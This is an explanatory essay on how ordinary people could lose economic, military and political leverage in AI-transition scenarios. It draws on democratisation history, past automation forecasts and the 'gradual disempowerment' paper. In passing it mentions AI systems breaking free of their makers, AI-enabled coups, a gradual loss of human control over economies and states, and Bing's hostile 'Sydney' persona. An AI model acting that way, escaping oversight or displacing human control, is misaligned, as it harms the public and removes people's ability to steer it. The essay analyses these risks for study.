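# How citizens lose leverage in published scenarios of the AI transition

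## What citizens' leverage is and how to read a scenario

Citizens have leverage when powerful people need something from them, such as their work, taxes, military service, votes or consent, and so must take their interests into account. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to care whether its people are healthy, educated and employed. Since 2025, researchers and forecasters have published accounts of how ordinary people could lose this leverage as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work they do. In many of these accounts, companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Some accounts end with a handful of people in charge, others end with AI systems in charge, and in a few, voters keep their influence.

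*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a tax on AI, argues that governments respond to people today because people drive the economy, and that a state that earned its money from AI would need its citizens about as little as a rentier state does. A rentier state lives on oil or some other resource instead of taxing work. The argument relies on the historical claim that rulers came to look after ordinary people because they depended on them. There is decent evidence for that claim, but also serious doubt about how far it applies.

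### Economic, coercive and political leverage

People have economic leverage as workers, taxpayers and customers because they can strike, quit, move away or stop buying. Much of this leverage needs no organising, since an employer who pays badly loses staff and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue.

Coercive leverage belongs to the people who carry out orders. A ruler who wants to jail the opposition needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and prison guards, and any of them can refuse, though they often do not. When part of the French army tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle during the Algerian war, the attempt failed because conscripts would not obey their immediate superiors. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, think this case was an exception. Conscripts helped to carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, and in the group's worldwide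 data, democracies with conscript armies were no safer from coups than those with professional armies. Soldiers in a working army find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and the officers' attitude probably matters more.

Political leverage means votes, protests and courts. Unlike other kinds of leverage, a vote counts the same whether or not anyone needs the voter, so a pensioner's ballot counts as much as a surgeon's. People who have lost their jobs to machines can still vote themselves an income if the vote keeps its power on its own. But if votes have only ever worked because people could also strike or mutiny, the vote may not last long once those threats are gone.

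### Why rulers came to need ordinary people

In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced a bill to widen the right to vote, although he said he firmly opposed universal suffrage. He told Parliament that his purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) accept his explanation and ask why a rich elite would give the vote to people who will use it to tax that elite, when it could give them money instead.

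Their answer is that nobody would believe a promise of money. In their model a rich minority rules a poor majority, and each year the poor can revolt with probability q. A revolution destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the rich with nothing, so in a year when the poor can revolt, the rich want to buy them off. The rich can tax themselves and pay the poor that year, or they can give the poor the vote, after which the poor set the taxes permanently. The poor know that payments will stop as soon as they can no longer revolt. Call N the most that a poor person could gain from redistribution in a year, and β the weight that people put on next year relative to this one. To a poor person, the vote is then better than the best available promise by β(1 − q)N a year, which is the value of the transfers that would not arrive in years when the poor cannot revolt.

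When the poor rarely threaten revolt (q is low), the gap is large and only the vote prevents a revolt. When they are organised well enough to threaten revolt nearly every year, the gap shrinks, the elite's promises become believable, and the elite can stay in power by paying the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got Bismarck's welfare programmes long before a working democracy, while Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the vote. If the poor can never revolt, the elite in the model neither pays them nor gives them the vote.

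The British record fits the theory reasonably well. The Swing Riots of 1830 came shortly before the Reform Act of 1832, and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866 came shortly before the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Riots and reforms can coincide for other reasons, however. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tried to address this by using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat, and they found strong support for the theory in Europe between 1820 and 1938. In 1848, for example, revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands (Democratic Audit, *The threat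 of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*).

The military version of the argument starts with railways. According to *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), they made it possible to field and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century. States that wanted such armies had to get very large numbers of men to risk their lives, and the vote was one thing they could offer in return. Ingesson and colleagues treat conscription as a tax that people pay in kind, so the old bargain of taxation for representation also applies to it.

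They tested this on 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still lacked the vote. These included 47 extensions of male suffrage. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 percent, war or no war. With conscription, it was 11.9 percent in wartime and 2.3 percent in peacetime, though the peacetime difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Britain, for example, relied on volunteers until the First World War, introduced conscription during the war, and abolished the property requirements for male voters in 1918.

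Fear of armed men coming home could produce the same pattern in the data. Ingesson and colleagues favour the bargain explanation because, if fear were the cause, they would expect conscription to bring broader democratic reforms too, especially just after wars, and they found no sign of this. This puts them somewhat at odds with Acemoglu and Robinson. The data are observational and cover only 47 events, which is not many to settle the question.

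Political scientists also have a more general account, selectorate theory, which covers dictators as well as democrats. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who has a chance of joining the group that keeps the ruler in power, and the winning coalition as that group itself. A ruler wants to stay in office and has a limited budget. If the budget is 100 million, a ruler who needs a thousand supporters can give each of them 100,000 and ignore everybody else. A ruler who needs five million supporters could give each of them only 20, which buys no loyalty, and does better to spend the money on schools, roads and courts, which benefit everyone, including people whose support the ruler does not need.

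The theory's main example is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he needed broad support and backed policies that improved living conditions. In the Congo he needed only the Force Publique, the small armed body that extracted the colony's wealth for him. He ruled there as a brutal tyrant and, according to Bueno de Mesquita's *Dateline Congo*, invested virtually nothing in improving conditions.

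The comparison's great merit is that it holds the ruler constant, but it holds little else constant. Belgium had a parliament and a constitution that Leopold had inherited and could not remove, and the Congo was a foreign possession. Racism is the obvious rival explanation. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, responds that Mobutu Sese Seko shared his subjects' race but also relied on a small coalition and looted the country. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* criticizes the theory more generally, questioning whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in autocracies where no formal institution settles who rules next.

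One finding is that leaders who can extract natural resources without raising taxes much are especially likely, when threatened, to shrink the coalition they answer to. Income from AI might have the same effect, but that is an open question.

### Whether rights outlast the need for people

The historical arguments explain how people won their rights, but they offer surprisingly little on whether people would keep those rights once rulers stopped needing the people themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a government cannot take the vote back. They argue in a footnote that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it is relatively hard for any group to shut them out again. In doing so, they already concede that institutions have some strength of their own.

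Ideas may also have mattered. *Redefining the Nation* accepts that threats and self-interest played a role, but argues that shared beliefs about who belongs to the political community also shaped who gained the vote and who lost it. Acemoglu and Robinson reject changing values as the main reason why poor men got the vote. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so it is hard to see why they would have moved elites in Sweden and Germany so much later than in Britain and France. But Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's enfranchisement mostly to a change in attitudes. Ingesson and colleagues instead credit women's part in the war effort. If they are right, dependence on citizens explains this case too.

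Habit is harder to test. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote from anybody as a result, even though the military's need for citizens had helped to win them that right. This is only limited reassurance, because both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. No established mass democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens in every respect at once, so we cannot settle the question from history.

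France shows that governments can take rights away and that people can get them back. The revolution of 1848 brought universal male suffrage. A law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon overthrew the republic. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, unrest, above all the uprising of the Paris Commune, pushed the elite to restore the republic, although no elite faction was committed to having one. The French could regain their rights because the regime still relied on an army that could be defeated, and people could still revolt.

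Lock-in is the point after which people who have lost leverage can no longer win it back. France in 1851 had not reached it. Lock-in can also happen without a coup. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people, states, companies and AI, describes how a government's temporary dominance in an emergency can "calcify into permanent authority" when no rule ends it, and recommends laws that switch emergency AI systems off automatically. A law that makes emergency powers permanent can still be reversed as long as people can strike, vote or refuse orders. In the more extreme accounts of AI, lock-in happens because none of these work any longer.

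### Forecasts, arguments, taxonomies and plans

The AI accounts have different purposes, so it is unfair to judge them all by the same standard. Some are forecasts. AI 2027, the best known, is a dated story of a few years of very rapid progress. Its publisher, the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls it a "descriptive forecast" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Because a forecast gives dates and an order of events, readers can check it as the dates pass, which is a large advantage over vaguer warnings.

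Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to test but less likely to be right in full. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of coming true (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), even though no single step looks doubtful. Detail also makes a story more convincing, because people judge events more probable when they can easily picture them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem. Readers of AI 2027 still took the date in the title as a firm prediction, and one of its writers had to explain in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that his own median date for AGI was 2028 and that a colleague's, as far as he recalled, was 2030 or 2032.

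A structural argument identifies a pressure and gives reasons to expect it to continue. For example, the gradual-disempowerment paper argues that people could lose influence step by step with no seizure of power, and the intelligence-curse essays argue that states and firms that get their income from AI would stop investing in people. Such arguments do not depend on getting any particular event right, which makes them more robust than a story but also hard to refute. They usually leave open how fast the pressure acts and whether something else outweighs it.

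A risk taxonomy, such as the report on AI-enabled coups (seizures of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters), sorts the ways something could go wrong. It helps in finding safeguards, because each route has its own weak points. But listing the routes does not show how likely they are, and a long list can make the risk look high.

Planners' sets of alternative futures have the same limitation. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cut 25 factors that could shape AI to nine yes-or-no questions, then reduced the 512 possible combinations of answers to around ten scenarios. It dropped some combinations as implausible. But it said it left out powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without large-scale misuse because misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because the happier case was unlikely. The number of bad endings in such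 a set therefore doesn't show how likely a bad ending is. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five futures from the British government's science office, leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. That is sensible for its purpose, but it also removes one of the main ways British voters might defend themselves.

Recommendations describe a future that their writers want. AI 2040, for example, is a plan in which most people stop working and democracy survives. A plan can show at most that some coherent path exists, and writing it out in full is a good way to find out if it doesn't. When the AI Futures Project drafted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it noticed that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist, and it had to add a crash programme to build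 it. But a plan that is coherent on paper can still depend on people doing things they have no reason to do.

The group has a test that works on every genre of scenario, which is to ask at each step whether everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. Writers on AI tend to apply it to governments and companies, but it applies equally to the public. If millions of people lose their incomes in a story and nobody strikes, riots or votes the government out, the story needs to explain why.

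There are four questions to ask of each scenario. Does the loss of leverage start with competition between firms, a government decision, or a plot by a few people? Which kind of leverage goes first, and do the others go with it or last longer? When does the loss become irreversible, and what has stopped working by then? What does the scenario assume about how capable AI becomes, how quickly, who controls it, and whether votes still matter once nobody needs the voters?

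## Older predictions that machines would make people unnecessary

Since the early nineteenth century, economists, engineers and novelists have predicted that machines would make large numbers of people unnecessary. Their forecasts of mass unemployment were mostly wrong, but they worked out many of the arguments that writers on AI now use. Like those writers, they disagreed about who would end up in charge.

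### Surplus workers in Ricardo and Marx

The economist David Ricardo believed for most of his career that labour-saving machines were good for everybody. He retracted this view in 1821, in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote there that workers who thought machinery often hurt them were right about the economics.

Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages each year. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages, and more than half of the jobs are gone. Ricardo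 asks why the capitalist should care whether total output is £3,000 or £15,000, as long as his profit holds up.

In this example the labourers lose their living while the owners lose nothing. Ricardo did not discuss political power, which few labourers had in 1821. He thought many of the displaced labourers would find work again, because machines make goods cheaper, so the rich can save more out of the same income, and those savings eventually pay for new jobs. Some could also become servants, and Ricardo noted that a landlord who spends his income on retainers employs far more people than one who spends it on furniture. But a servant who depends on one rich household's tastes has much less to bargain with than a weaver whose cloth the whole country buys.

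Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that capitalist growth keeps putting people out of work, and that employers benefit from this. The unemployed form an "industrial reserve army" that employers can hire in a boom and drop in a slump, and their availability forces everyone who still has a job to accept lower pay. Employed workers therefore lose bargaining power to the owners of capital. Marx's unemployed are still useful to employers, though, while most of the accounts written after 1950 are about people whom nobody will ever need to hire again.

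### Machines that replace judgement

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), he argued that the industrial revolution had already left people who had only physical strength to sell with nothing that anyone would pay for. He expected computers to do the same to people who sold routine judgement, in offices as well as factories. He thought that a computer able to run a factory would soon cost only a few thousand dollars, and that the new machines would become established within ten to twenty years, or within five if there was another big war.

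Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". He argued that no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so wages fall as machines get cheaper, even if people can't live on them. He expected unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", and he thought industrialists would take quick profits and leave the public to deal with the damage.

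Wiener also had a political worry, separate from unemployment. A French friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a computer that would predict how people behave and so let the state outplay all of them. Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such a machine to control everybody else, though he did not believe it could rule by itself.

Kurt Vonnegut, whom Brain Pickings (2018) lists among the people Wiener influenced, worked in public relations at General Electric before publishing *Player Piano* (1952). The novel is set after a war in which managers and engineers learned to run the factories while the workers were away fighting. Machines now make nearly everything, and the engineers run the country. Everyone else gets a house, appliances and insurance, and can choose between the army and a public-works corps that mends roads. They still vote,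 but the president they elect has almost no say over the economy. Rebels smash the machines, but the rebellion fails, and people soon start repairing the machines for fun.

The displaced people in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* have lost their usefulness, and with it any way to make the engineers listen to them. They are not poor, though, so the book does not fit well with Wiener's forecast of a depression.

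### Detroit and the Triple Revolution

James Boggs, who worked on the line at Chrysler in Detroit, thought that people displaced by machines would be a danger to the system and that other workers would turn against them. His book *The American Revolution* (1963, reprinted in *Pages from a Black Radical's Notebook*, 2011) describes a machine shop that had employed 1,800 people at Chrysler's old Jefferson plant. A new plant in Trenton, Michigan, did the same work with 596 people and also supplied Chrysler's other plants. Farmers displaced by tractors in the 1920s could move to the city and work on the assembly line, but Boggs thought that laid-off autoworkers "have nowhere to go". Farmers stopped breeding mules when they no longer needed them, but nobody can do that with people.

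Boggs pays more attention than the others to how workers lost the power to strike, which he says happened before they lost their jobs. Chrysler workers walked out without union approval 700 times in three years. The union, about which Boggs was not neutral, then agreed that the company could dismiss anyone who did so after one warning. Those who still had jobs took all the overtime they could get. He expected working taxpayers to resent paying to feed the unemployed, and some to prefer letting people starve. The companies gained, helped by the federal government, which subsidised automation in the name of defence and research.

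On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included Boggs, the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", its word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. Life (1964) called the members "far-out thinkers". The committee argued that people had a claim on what the economy produced because they had jobs, and that machines were breaking that link. A durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more throughout the decade, and Black unemployment was regularly more than double the white rate. The committee foresaw a permanent class of poor and jobless people in a rich economy, with Black Americans the first to join it.

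The committee wanted the government to give every family an adequate income as a right, and to plan the economy under democratic control. It also hoped that people freed from unfulfilling work would have more time to be citizens. The committee did not explain why a government would go on paying people whose work it no longer needed. It gave part of an answer when it warned of "political chaos" and pointed to the civil rights movement as the voice of all the disadvantaged. This partial answer resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites give way.

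In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), the sociologist Sidney Willhelm argued that white America had exploited Black workers for centuries and was now ceasing to need them at all, which was worse. Exploited workers can at least strike. He compared Black workers' position with that of Native Americans, whose land white settlers had wanted much more than their labour. His *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America* (1986) is subtitled "A Prelude to Genocide?" In 1964, he and a colleague had written that the situation of Black Americans was an early sign of what would happen to many other people.

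### From horses to the whole population

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, argued in 1983 that people in general, not just one group, would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as farm horses did when tractors arrived. In Ricardo's earlier example, horses replace people. A farmer finds that he would earn more by feeding horses the food that supports fifty labourers, and the labourers lose their jobs.

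The horse comparison is about whether a worker's wage can cover the cost of living. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse can't compete by working for less once a tractor ploughs for less than the price of the horse's feed. Economists sometimes reply that comparative advantage will always leave people some work, because as long as machines are scarce, it pays to use them where they are best and leave the rest to people. This shows that some wage exists at which people would find work, but not that they could live on it. Abundant machines would push that wage down, which was Wiener's point about slave labour.

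The comparison between workers and horses is weaker on ownership and politics, because horses could not own property or vote. People who lose their wages can still live well if they own some of the machines or control a government that taxes the machines. Leontief thought that governments would have to find new ways of distributing income.

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the question of control in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He quotes a long passage that had impressed him before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy condemned Kaczynski but thought his reasoning deserved an answer.

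Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. People may then let the machines make all the decisions. This could happen without anyone seizing power, because society becomes so complicated and so dependent on its machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Alternatively, people may keep control, with ordinary people controlling their own cars and personal computers while a tiny elite controls the large systems. The elite no longer needs anyone else's work, so the masses are a burden to it. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a kind one might keep them fed and occupied with hobbies, rather like Vonnegut's engineers. Writers today still disagree about which of these outcomes is more likely.

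Both endings depend on the premise that machines do everything better, which Kaczynski assumes without argument. He also gives the public no part in the story, though there would presumably be elections between the time people begin to lose their jobs and the time the elite can ignore them.

### Jobs after the automation scare

The Ad Hoc Committee predicted that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if cybernation spread to services. Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The committee also expected no substantial fall in Black unemployment. The rate for Black and other non-white workers fell from 9.6 to 6.4 percent over the same period, though it was still twice the white rate. Overall unemployment fell from 5.2 to 3.5 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 69 million jobs in 1964 and about 137 million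 in 2000. The share of adults in work also rose, from 56 to 64 percent, mainly because many more women took paid jobs.

President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers held that more investment and consumer spending would help displaced workers more than anything else. Commentary's *Automation and the State* reported this position without much sympathy. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) describes how seriously the press took the national commission that studied the problem. In 1966 the commission largely agreed with the Council, blaming slow growth in demand for most of the unemployment.

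The late 1960s were an imperfect test of these predictions, because the Vietnam War raised military spending and drafted young men out of the labour market. Ricardo had observed that a war employs many men who lose their jobs when it ends, and unemployment did climb back to 5.9 percent by 1971. But employment kept growing for decades after the war, so war can't be the main explanation for the growth.

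Detroit fared worse than the national figures suggest. The historian Thomas Sugrue found in *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* that the city lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, while its working-age population grew. The city's total population fell from 1.85 million in 1950 to about 640,000 in 2020. Automation was only one cause. Companies also moved plants to the suburbs and to other states, as Chrysler did with the machine shop that Boggs described, and many employers would not hire Black workers for the jobs that remained. Boggs was largely right about Detroit, where he lived, but wrong about the country as a whole in the 1960s, since national factory employment kept rising until 1979.

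### What the displaced lost and kept

Boggs grew up in Dallas County, Alabama. According to the introduction to his 1963 book, more than 57 percent of the county's 57,000 people were Black, and only 130 of them were registered to vote in 1963. Two years later, the marches from Selma, the county seat, helped bring about the Voting Rights Act. In neighbouring Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent in 1964 to about 60 percent in 1967.

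Cotton planters stopped needing Black workers as machines went from harvesting less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 to nearly all of it by 1970. Black Southerners won the vote during these years, though they should have been losing ground if rights simply followed the need for labour.

The sociologist Doug McAdam argues in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982) that planters had needed cheap labour under tight control, so the collapse of the cotton economy weakened their reason to keep Black people down. It also sent millions of Black people to cities, where they could organise, and to Northern states, where they could vote. A ruler who doesn't need people also has less reason to coerce them. This challenges the view that being unnecessary always costs people their rights. The challenge is limited, however, because the civil rights movement still used economic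 leverage (the Montgomery bus boycott worked because the bus company needed Black passengers) and because Northern industry still wanted the people whom the cotton planters did not.

Detroit's workers could still vote, and in 1973 they helped elect Coleman Young, a former autoworker and union organiser, as the city's first Black mayor. But employers and taxpayers were leaving, and the city could not tax factories that had moved away. In 2013, shortly before Detroit went bankrupt, the governor of Michigan appointed an emergency manager who could overrule the mayor and council. Michigan's voters had struck down the previous emergency-manager law in a November 2012 referendum, but the legislature passed a replacement within weeks. Flint, another shrinking car town, was under a state-appointed manager when it began drawing its water from the Flint River in 2014. The city did not treat the water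 to prevent corrosion, so it released lead from the pipes.

Detroit got its local government back by the end of 2014, and its residents could vote in state and national elections throughout, so the loss was partial and temporary. Such losses fell on cities with little left to tax, roughly as a theory of leverage would predict.

Felony convictions took the vote from some people for longer. The Sentencing Project, a research and advocacy group, estimates that they kept about 1.2 million Americans from voting in 1976 and about 6.1 million in 2016, with Black Americans much more likely to be among them. How much of the rise in imprisonment came from the loss of industrial jobs is disputed, and harsher sentencing laws certainly played a large part. The most direct case of people losing a vote because they had lost a job is small. Boggs reports that his union let unemployed members keep their membership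 and their vote only if they reported to the local during the last ten days of every month.

In all of these cases, the displaced workers were a minority in an economy that still needed most of its people. Unlike the horses in Leontief's comparison, they had relatives, fellow union members and political allies whom employers still needed.

### The assumption that failed

Wiener, Boggs and the Ad Hoc Committee were right that machines would take over many of the jobs people were doing, but they wrongly treated those jobs as nearly all the jobs there would ever be. Cheaper goods left people with money to spend on other things, and someone had to provide them. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Boggs acknowledged that displaced workers could build schools and hospitals, but he wrote that a capitalist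 society would not pay for it because there was no profit in it. Public and private employers went on to hire very large numbers of people in education and health.

Ricardo thought that new savings would eventually create work for everyone again. He was also confident that owners could not do without people entirely, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which was a reasonable assumption in 1821.

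Writers on AI now doubt that displaced workers will find new jobs. The power loom took weavers' jobs, but it could not do other work, such as keeping accounts. AGI would by definition also be able to do most of the work that people invent after losing their old jobs. It could also help design and run the machines, which removes Ricardo's reassurance. The speed of the change matters too. Ricardo expected inventions to arrive gradually, but even when a country has decades to adjust, a place can fare badly, as Detroit did.

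Earlier writers also believed that machines had caught up with people, and this should count somewhat against the recent scenarios. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution repeated a claim by the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. But a high school graduate who lost a job in a machine shop could learn to sell insurance, which the machine that replaced him could not do. The argument that this time is different therefore depends on whether an AI system that takes over someone's job can also learn that person's next one, at least as quickly as the person can and for less money.

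## Gradual disempowerment: influence lost without a seizure of power

If AI can learn each new job faster and more cheaply than people can, the public could lose its influence without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how companies, governments and individuals could each hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people no longer steer anything important. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden event, such as an AI system breaking free of its makers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. A version of the 2025 paper appeared that July at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

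*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want today, but that nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they run on human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, the paper argues, both influences weaken. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Because the systems affect one another, a failure in one spreads to the rest. If enough fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

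### Explicit control and implicit alignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually means that an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions too, so an economy is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They don't claim such an economy is fair.

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. Implicit alignment requires no such intention. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas who don't have to care about her, and most of them are thinking about their own pay. They serve her because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work.

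People's explicit control over institutions often depends on being needed. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers' work, and an election result takes effect only if officials and soldiers act on it. Because no economy or state has run without people, we can easily credit the vote with benefits that came from people being needed. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the cruellest governments have relied on people, so the population kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. They think AI could remove that limit.

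### The economy

Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of American GDP when GDP is measured as income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent when it is measured as spending. Because people earn most of the income and do most of the buying, firms make what people want. If AI does the work, the income goes mainly to whoever owns the AI, and firms cater to those owners instead. People also lose deliberate ways of steering the economy, such as refusing to work for a company that does harm, because the company could staff itself with AI.

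Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms would switch to AI even if nobody wanted the overall result. A firm that waits for human approval would lose ground to rivals that let AI choose suppliers and investments. AI is also easier to expand, because an accountant takes years to train, while a company can copy a trained model for the price of the computers that run it. Finally, firms that employ people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few such costs apply to AI.

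The other reason is anticipatory disinvestment, which can begin before AI is good enough to do the job. If hospitals expect software to read X-rays in ten years, they have less reason to train radiologists now, and in ten years they may need the software because they have too few radiologists. The loop doesn't always start, though. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals kept training them and demand for them stayed high.

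Wages may be a poor warning sign. In the paper's simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it can do all of them. Cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable for a while, but eventually too many people compete for the few that are left.

The process could stop at what the paper calls relative disempowerment. Shares, welfare payments or a universal basic income keep people comfortable and may make them richer than today, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. GDP grows quickly, so the usual statistics look excellent, while a growing share of output goes to AI operations such as building computing infrastructure.

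In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. AI operations use land, energy and raw materials, and could outbid people for them. Food and housing could become very expensive while entertainment becomes almost free. Firms might also stop making things that only people need if people had little money to spend.

### Culture

Culture affects citizens' bargaining power because people need some shared beliefs to organise a strike or vote out a government. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as competing for followers, much as species compete to survive. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes and money, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. All have needed living people to carry them, which has limited the harm they could do. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade sex,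 had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out.

AI systems could keep an idea circulating even if it ruined everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to let AI into their culture willingly, because it offers patience and affection that other people often don't, and because those who stay out will be at a disadvantage once their friends and colleagues use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, adds that people working with AI could outcompete people working without it, even if what they produced together drifted away from human values.

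Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. As the group says, the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep the character from appearing. The case is decent evidence that AI systems can preserve a cultural pattern, but not that people can't suppress one.

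Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence on the countries they live in. In absolute disempowerment, networks of AI systems shape most of what people know and use people as a resource in cultural battles they barely understand.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes posted on an online forum, objects that people would still be the paying audience. Those whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were thriving. Kulveit replied in the comments that culture shapes what the audience wants. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate in the United States, though their owners have almost no economic power. This shows that influence doesn't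 require wealth, but the accounts are still run by people trying to earn a living.

### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, and to apply the law as officials and judges. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed skilled workers and so had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Street protests and American pressure also contributed in both countries, so the need for skilled workers explains only part of the change.

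If AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would need their citizens less. The intelligence-curse essays take this argument much further. Governments also need the loyalty of soldiers and police, who might overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it pushes them too far or harms the communities they come from. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and a government that could predict unrest could shut down a protest before it had any effect. How much leverage citizens would lose depends on how often soldiers hold back today, and the record of conscript armies in coups gives little reason to think they often do.

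Governments face three pressures to use AI, even if their leaders mean well. Countries compete with one another, AI administrators are fast and cheap, and if the government controls them successfully, they don't take bribes or build up power of their own.

Relative disempowerment could look like good government, with crime falling, services improving and elections continuing. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says, and other AI systems carry the laws out. Voters would be in much the same position as those in *Player Piano*. The government could also roll back their rights more easily than it can now. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as threats to manage, and the law becomes too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

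### How profits buy policy and policy raises profits

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people usually expect to keep societal systems in check, such as states regulating companies and voters restraining states, can also carry harmful influence. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both public opinion and the law.

In an invented example of how this could work with AI, a company pays a clerk $50,000 a year, plus $10,000 in payroll taxes and other costs that the law requires of employers. AI could do the job for $55,000, so switching saves the company $5,000. If lawmakers put a matching $10,000 tax on the AI, it would cost $65,000 and the clerk would keep the job. A company that has replaced 10,000 clerks therefore saves $50 million a year as long as the tax doesn't pass. It could spend $5 million of that on lobbyists, campaign donations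 and advertisements to oppose the tax.

The clerks' union, which collected $500 a year in dues from each clerk, has lost $5 million a year and the power to call a strike. The company also matters more to the region's economy, so local politicians have a reason to please it even without a donation. When the tax next comes up, its supporters are weaker and its opponents richer. The company can then ask for more, such as an end to rules that require a person to approve each decision, which would let it replace more of its staff.

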